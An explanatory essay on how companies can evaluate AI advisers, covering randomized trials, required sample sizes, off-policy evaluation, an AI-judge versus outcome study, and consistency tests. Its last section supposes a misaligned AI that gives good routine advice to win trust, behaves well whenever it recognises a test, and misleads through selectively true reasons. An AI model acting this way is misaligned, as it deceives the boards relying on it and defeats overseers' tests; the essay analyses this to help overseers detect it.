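Researchers can compare an AI with another adviser by averaging over many decisions. For example, a lottery could assign 1,000 boards that are each considering a change of strategy, half to follow the AI and half to follow a consultant. Each board would later report whether it met its revenue target. If 60% of the AI group and 50% of the consultant group succeed, following the AI instead of the consultant raises the success rate by about 10 percentage points. Researchers don't have to work out what any board's rejected option would have produced, because the other group shows how similar boards do with the other adviser.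 Good and bad luck also tend to cancel out over many decisions, which leaves less room for outcome bias.

Like any average effect, the result does not show whether a particular recommendation helped. An AI with a 10-point lead can still have persuaded some boards to make decisions that led to a loss.

### How many decisions it takes

A lead of 10 points is hard to detect. Researchers usually want a test with 80% power at the 5% level, which means that it detects a real difference 80% of the time and reports one by mistake only 5% of the time when there is none. If the advisers' success rates are p and q, each adviser needs about

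n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

decisions, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power.

| Success rates | Decisions for each adviser |
|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 36 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 55% and 50% | about 1,560 |
| 52% and 50% | about 9,800 |

Distinguishing an adviser with a 60% success rate from one with a 50% success rate takes 770 decisions, counting both advisers' decisions together. A company that changes strategy once in ten years would take 7,700 years to make that many. Its record is more likely to be something like seven successes in ten large decisions of various kinds. An adviser with a true success rate of 50% would do at least that well 17% of the time, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 35% to 93%.

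Recording both advisers' recommendations before anyone decides reduces the number of decisions the test needs. Suppose the AI and the consultant agree on 80% of decisions, and following the AI is 10 points better in the rest. The AI's overall lead is then only 2 points, and a trial covering every decision needs about 19,600 of them. If the companies draw lots only when the advisers disagree, they need about 770 disagreements, or about 3,850 decisions in total. That is still far too many for one company, so the evidence has to come from many. But if they all ask the same AI and it advises them all to enter the same market, a single downturn there could ruin hundreds of them, and those results would be much weaker evidence than hundreds of independent ones.

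### Trials of advice

For *Heads or Tails* (2016), the economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people who could not make up their minds tossed a virtual coin, which told them either to make a change or to leave things as they were. The site produced 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 on whether to quit a job. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

After two months, people whose coin toss favored change were about 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people whose toss favored no change. On important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, the gap was only about 12 points. Most people therefore did what they would have done anyway, so Levitt divided the difference in happiness between the two groups by the difference in the share who had made the change. Suppose the first group's average happiness is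 0.12 points higher and the share who made the change is 12 percentage points higher. Making the change then raised happiness by one point on average among people whose choice depended on the coin, provided that the coin affected happiness only through the choice.

By this method, making an important change raised people's happiness six months later by about one standard deviation, a large effect. For less important decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, the estimated effect was close to zero. Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2021), the published version, also reports that people told to make an important change were more satisfied with their decisions.

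In effect, Levitt compared an adviser who always recommended change with one who always recommended staying put, neither of whom knew anything about the person. The first did better on important decisions, but only among people so undecided that a coin could sway them. A similar trial with boards would be much more relevant to an evenly split board than to one with a clear favourite. Even the split board could not learn from the trial whether it would be among those that lost by changing.

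The participants were also unusual, since Levitt recruited most of them through social media linked to his popular-economics project, *Freakonomics*. Only 8,159 completed surveys came back after six months. As a check, friends and relatives reported what participants had done. About 86% of those who had followed the coin answered the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those who had not. Levitt concludes that the survey probably exaggerates the coin's influence on choices, but sees less reason to suspect a strong bias in the estimated effect on happiness.

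A 2023 trial came closer to the board's situation, although it used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested an AI adviser with small business owners in Kenya (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that they recruited 640 owners of businesses ranging from car washes to farms and gave half of them access to the adviser through WhatsApp. Four in five had never used generative AI.

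*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the AI assistant had no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which advice they acted on.

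If half of all firms lose 10% and the other half gain 15%, the average gain is 2.5%, which a trial of 640 firms could easily miss. The finding would then be "no effect on average", even though the adviser affected every firm in the trial. To apply the result to one business, its owner would need to know which half it belonged to and use the adviser as the owners in the trial did. A board that carries out everything the AI recommends is using it differently from an owner who picks among its suggestions.

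Some newer trials are much larger, but they concern small, frequent choices. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial in which Alibaba gave some of its 5,940 newer customer service agents an AI assistant that suggested what to do in a chat. The agents handled about 2.56 million chats in four weeks. Because Alibaba randomised agents rather than chats, the effective sample is closer to 5,940 than to 2.56 million, but it is still ample. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers randomised trials that measured short-term sales on an online retail platform with millions of users and products. Averages like these can guide a firm that wants AI at its own help desk or in its own shop, but not the app company's decision about whether to sell to employers.

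One recent trial studied whole companies. According to gentic.news, researchers recruited 515 young startups and showed some of their founders examples of how other firms used AI. Those startups went on to use AI 44% more and had 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. However, the trial randomized only who saw the examples, and founders could use AI for coding or marketing as well as for advice. The result suggests that a firm may gain from learning what AI can do, but it doesn't show that a firm should follow an AI's recommendation on strategy.

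Trials of AI also go out of date quickly, and an old result may not apply even when the new model gives the same advice. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that flags every patient as high-risk will probably influence doctors less than a more accurate one, even for a patient whom both models flag.

### Estimating a new adviser's results from old records

Companies that cannot wait for a trial may have records of decisions they made with an earlier adviser. Statisticians can use such records to estimate how a new adviser would have done, a method called off-policy evaluation. They give each recorded result more weight if the new adviser is likelier than the old one to choose the action taken, and less weight if it is less likely. With n past decisions, the estimated average result is

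(1/n) × the sum of Y × new(a | x) / old(a | x),

where Y is the result, a is the action taken, x is what the record contains about the case, and new(a | x) and old(a | x) are the probabilities that each adviser chooses that action in such a case.

Suppose 100 similar payments companies followed an old adviser that recommended splitting the software 80% of the time and tidying it 20% of the time. Of the 80 that split, 40 succeeded, and of the 20 that tidied, 14 did. The new adviser would recommend splitting 40% of the time and tidying 60%. Each split gets a weight of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and each tidying gets 0.6/0.2, or 3. The new adviser's estimated success rate is (40 × 0.5 + 14 × 3)/100, or 62%, compared with the old adviser's 54%.

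This works only with overlap, the condition that each option being evaluated was sometimes chosen in comparable cases. Suppose the old adviser always recommended splitting and 50 of the 100 companies succeeded. Each split now gets a weight of 0.4, and the formula gives the new adviser an estimated success rate of 20%. This estimate is low because the records contain no results for the 60% of cases in which the new adviser would recommend tidying, so the formula in effect counts them all as failures. Dividing by the total of the weights raises the estimate to 50%, but that is only the success rate of splitting.

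A little overlap is not much better. If one company in 100 had tidied its software, its result would get a weight of 60, so the estimate would be about 80% if that company succeeded and 20% if it failed.

If an AI always gives the same answer to the same question and everyone follows it, there is no overlap. This is also why Babichenko's outsider could learn nothing about rejected options from honest parties. A company can create some overlap by choosing at random in a small share of cases where a mistake would do little harm. The records must also contain everything that influenced both the choice and the result. If the 20 companies tidied because their engineers knew that their code was already in good shape, the 70% success rate is partly due to the condition of the code.

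### The advice that fits no category

Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, applied a more elaborate version of this method to AI business advice. The researchers, who work at the accounting software company Intuit, trained an open model to advise businesses on raising gross profit. During training, another AI scored each recommendation against ten criteria, such as whether it cited a figure and acknowledged the main risk, and gave no points to harmful advice. A model trained this way may only learn to get high scores from that AI, so the researchers also checked its advice against what had happened to real businesses.

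They used a separate AI to match each recommendation to one of 60 standard actions. Then they estimated each action's effect on yearly growth in gross profit with a "doubly robust" formula. For one business in the records, it is

(m₁ − m₀) + A(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − A)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e).

Here m₁ and m₀ are the predicted growth with and without the action, e is the estimated probability that such a business takes it, A is 1 if the business took it and 0 if not, and Y is its actual growth. The formula corrects the predicted effect for the prediction's error, and corrects it more when the business made an unlikely choice. Suppose the model predicts growth of 8% with the action and 5% without it, and a business that had a 20% chance of taking the action takes it and grows by 9%. Its figure is 3 + 1/0.2, or 8 percentage points. A single figure like this means little, but the average over many businesses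 is right if either the predictions or the probabilities are right, as long as there is overlap and no important reason for the choice is missing from the records.

| Adviser | Judge's score out of 10 | Estimated effect on growth | Advice with a negative estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 9.51 | 0.0228 | 15.5% |
| Same model before training | 8.46 | 0.0170 | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | 0.0104 | 23.2% |
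| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | 0.0082 | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | 0.0028 | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.0025 | 36.2% |

Before its training, the model ranked last according to the judge but second according to the records. The judge liked Claude Opus 4.5's advice, but the recommended actions had a slightly negative estimated effect. Well-written advice is evidently not the same as useful advice, and a board that reads only the AI's report sees only how well the advice is written.

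The estimates do not cover all the advice. Ben Shoham and colleagues left out recommendations that matched none of the 60 actions with enough confidence, and they discarded estimates based on too few comparable businesses. Only 49 of the actions had enough data. They do not report how many recommendations they dropped, and they acknowledge that those they kept may be unrepresentative. Suppose 70 of an adviser's 100 recommendations are ordinary and raise growth by 2 points each, while 30 are unusual and lower it by 5 each. If the unusual ones were left out, the adviser would score 2, although its true average is −0.1. Companies most need evidence about unusual recommendations, and telling a consumer-app company to sell to employers may well be unusual.

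Each recommendation that did match was given the average effect of its action among businesses about equally likely to take it, so a clever plan to cut supplier costs and a clumsy one would get the same score. That effect was measured against businesses that took some other listed action, which may not be the option a particular company rejected. The trained model's narrow 95% interval, from 0.0211 to 0.0246, covers only the variation between runs of the model and leaves out error in the estimated effects. Ben Shoham and colleagues seem right to present the figures as a way of ranking advisers and not as evidence of profits earned.

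### People, AI or both

A company can also let its staff decide alone, show them the AI's advice, or let the AI decide. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) developed a method for comparing all three and applied it to 9,855 bail cases in Utah. The judge saw a risk score and an accompanying recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. The score is a simple formula based on the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, so it is a far more limited adviser than a language model.

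The lottery lets researchers compare judges who saw the score with judges who did not. But no defendant's bail depended on the score alone, so estimating how well it would do by itself requires overlap. Judges without the score released only about one in five of the defendants who would have been released on the score alone, and the estimate for the rest depends on how well that fifth represents them. The researchers had the great advantage of obtaining the files, including the police officers' written accounts, from which Utah's judges made these decisions without a hearing. The payments company's head of engineering also relies on conversations and years of memory, which no file contains.

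The choice between the systems also depended on values. Judges who saw the score imposed bail less often. The more heavily Imai and colleagues penalized bail, the wider the range of other assumptions under which these judges did better than judges who didn't see the score. The result also changed with how much weight they gave to regret over holding someone who would not have offended anyway. Similarly, a payments company whose AI preferred cheap designs and whose engineers preferred reliable ones would have to decide what avoiding an hour of outage is worth before it could say who chose better.

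### Consistency without outcomes

Three years is a long time to wait for a verdict on an adviser. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a test that needs no outcomes. It measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability and added up. If V(r) is the expected utility of option r, the agent chooses it with probability

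exp(αV(r)) / the sum of exp(αV(j)) over all the options j.

This is called a softmax rule, and α measures the agent's sensitivity to expected utility. Suppose two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. An agent with an α of 0 chooses at random, one with an α of 10 picks the better option 73% of the time, and one with an α of 50 picks it more than 99% of the time.

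Helzner tried the method on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose which insurance claims deserved investigation and which gambles to take on urns with partly unknown contents. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. GPT-4o's α fell as the temperature rose in both tasks, from about 110 to 52 in the gambles. Claude's showed no clear trend in either. Temperature may still have affected Claude, because in the insurance task the test could reliably detect only trends of at least about 36 points per unit of temperature, and even GPT-4o's was about 25.

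An AI can have a high α and still give bad advice. The method infers the agent's beliefs and values from its choices, then measures how well the choices fit them. An AI could recommend selling to employers with perfect consistency because it wrongly believes that nine out of ten renew their contracts, or because its real aim is to increase its vendor's sales. Helzner gives a similar example, in which an agent that dislikes unknown odds looks fully consistent because the model attributes pessimistic beliefs to it. The choices also barely distinguish beliefs from values, so the company cannot use the fitted model to find out what the AI is aiming for.

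The test is better at exposing careless advice. Helzner had to vary the order of the options because early runs showed that a model's choice could depend on an option's position. A board can check for this in a few minutes. If the AI recommends the employer strategy when it is listed first and the consumer strategy when the order is reversed, the board has reason to distrust the AI regardless of how either strategy would turn out.

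### From routine decisions to rare ones

Suppose the AI has advised the app company on 1,000 small matters, such as discounts and advertisements, without one seriously bad recommendation. This record is strong evidence about the next small matter, where the chance of a serious error is probably below 0.3%. But it has no overlap with a change of strategy, because it contains no comparable cases.

Results can fail to carry over from one kind of decision to another even when nobody intends any harm. In Levitt's experiment, making a change had little effect on happiness when the decision was minor and a large effect when it was important. Someone who tested the advice "make the change" only on diets and hair dye would have concluded that it hardly mattered. An AI may also be worse at rare decisions because it has had less feedback on them.

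A capable AI whose aims differ from the company's is a more serious problem. It would have a reason to give excellent advice on discounts, because a good record might persuade the board to trust it with larger decisions, where it could gain more from bad advice. Suppose the board thinks there is a 5% chance that its AI is like this. A trustworthy AI and a patient, untrustworthy one would both make good recommendations on discounts, so the probability would still be 5% after 1,000 of them, or after a million more.

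One reply is that a company can test the AI on more than routine cases, using past strategic decisions from other companies, invented crises and choices with steadily rising stakes, all presented as real. Suppose an untrustworthy AI recognises such a test 90% of the time, behaves well when it does, and gives itself away when it does not. If the tests are independent, it passes all 20 of them only 12% of the time. When the AI passes them all, the board's estimate of the probability that it is untrustworthy falls from 5% to about 0.6%, assuming that a trustworthy AI always passes.

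The calculation depends on the tests being independent. If all 20 have the same flaw, such as accounts that are too tidy, an AI that recognises one as a test will recognise them all. It then passes the whole series 90% of the time, and the board's 5% falls only to about 4.5%. Varying the cases helps to the extent that it varies the clues that they are tests, and many tests from one template provide little more evidence than one. Someone also has to recognise bad advice. That is easy if the AI recommends something ruinous, but much harder if it recommends the slightly worse of two reasonable strategies, because nobody knows how the other would have turned out.

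The company can also have the AI record its reasons, which breaks one large claim into several smaller ones. The board can then check whether nine out of ten employers renew contracts for similar products, even though it cannot check whether selling to employers will beat staying with consumers. This is a good way to catch honest mistakes, but it is weaker against an AI that means to mislead, which could give only true reasons while leaving out a third option or a known risk. The written reasons may also have had little to do with how the AI reached its recommendation. A well-argued case should not reassure the board much, since the judge in the Intuit study gave a score of nearly nine out of ten to advice with a negative estimated effect. The board can be more confident if outsiders can check the facts the choice depends on, and if the recommendation still holds without the claims that nobody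 can check.
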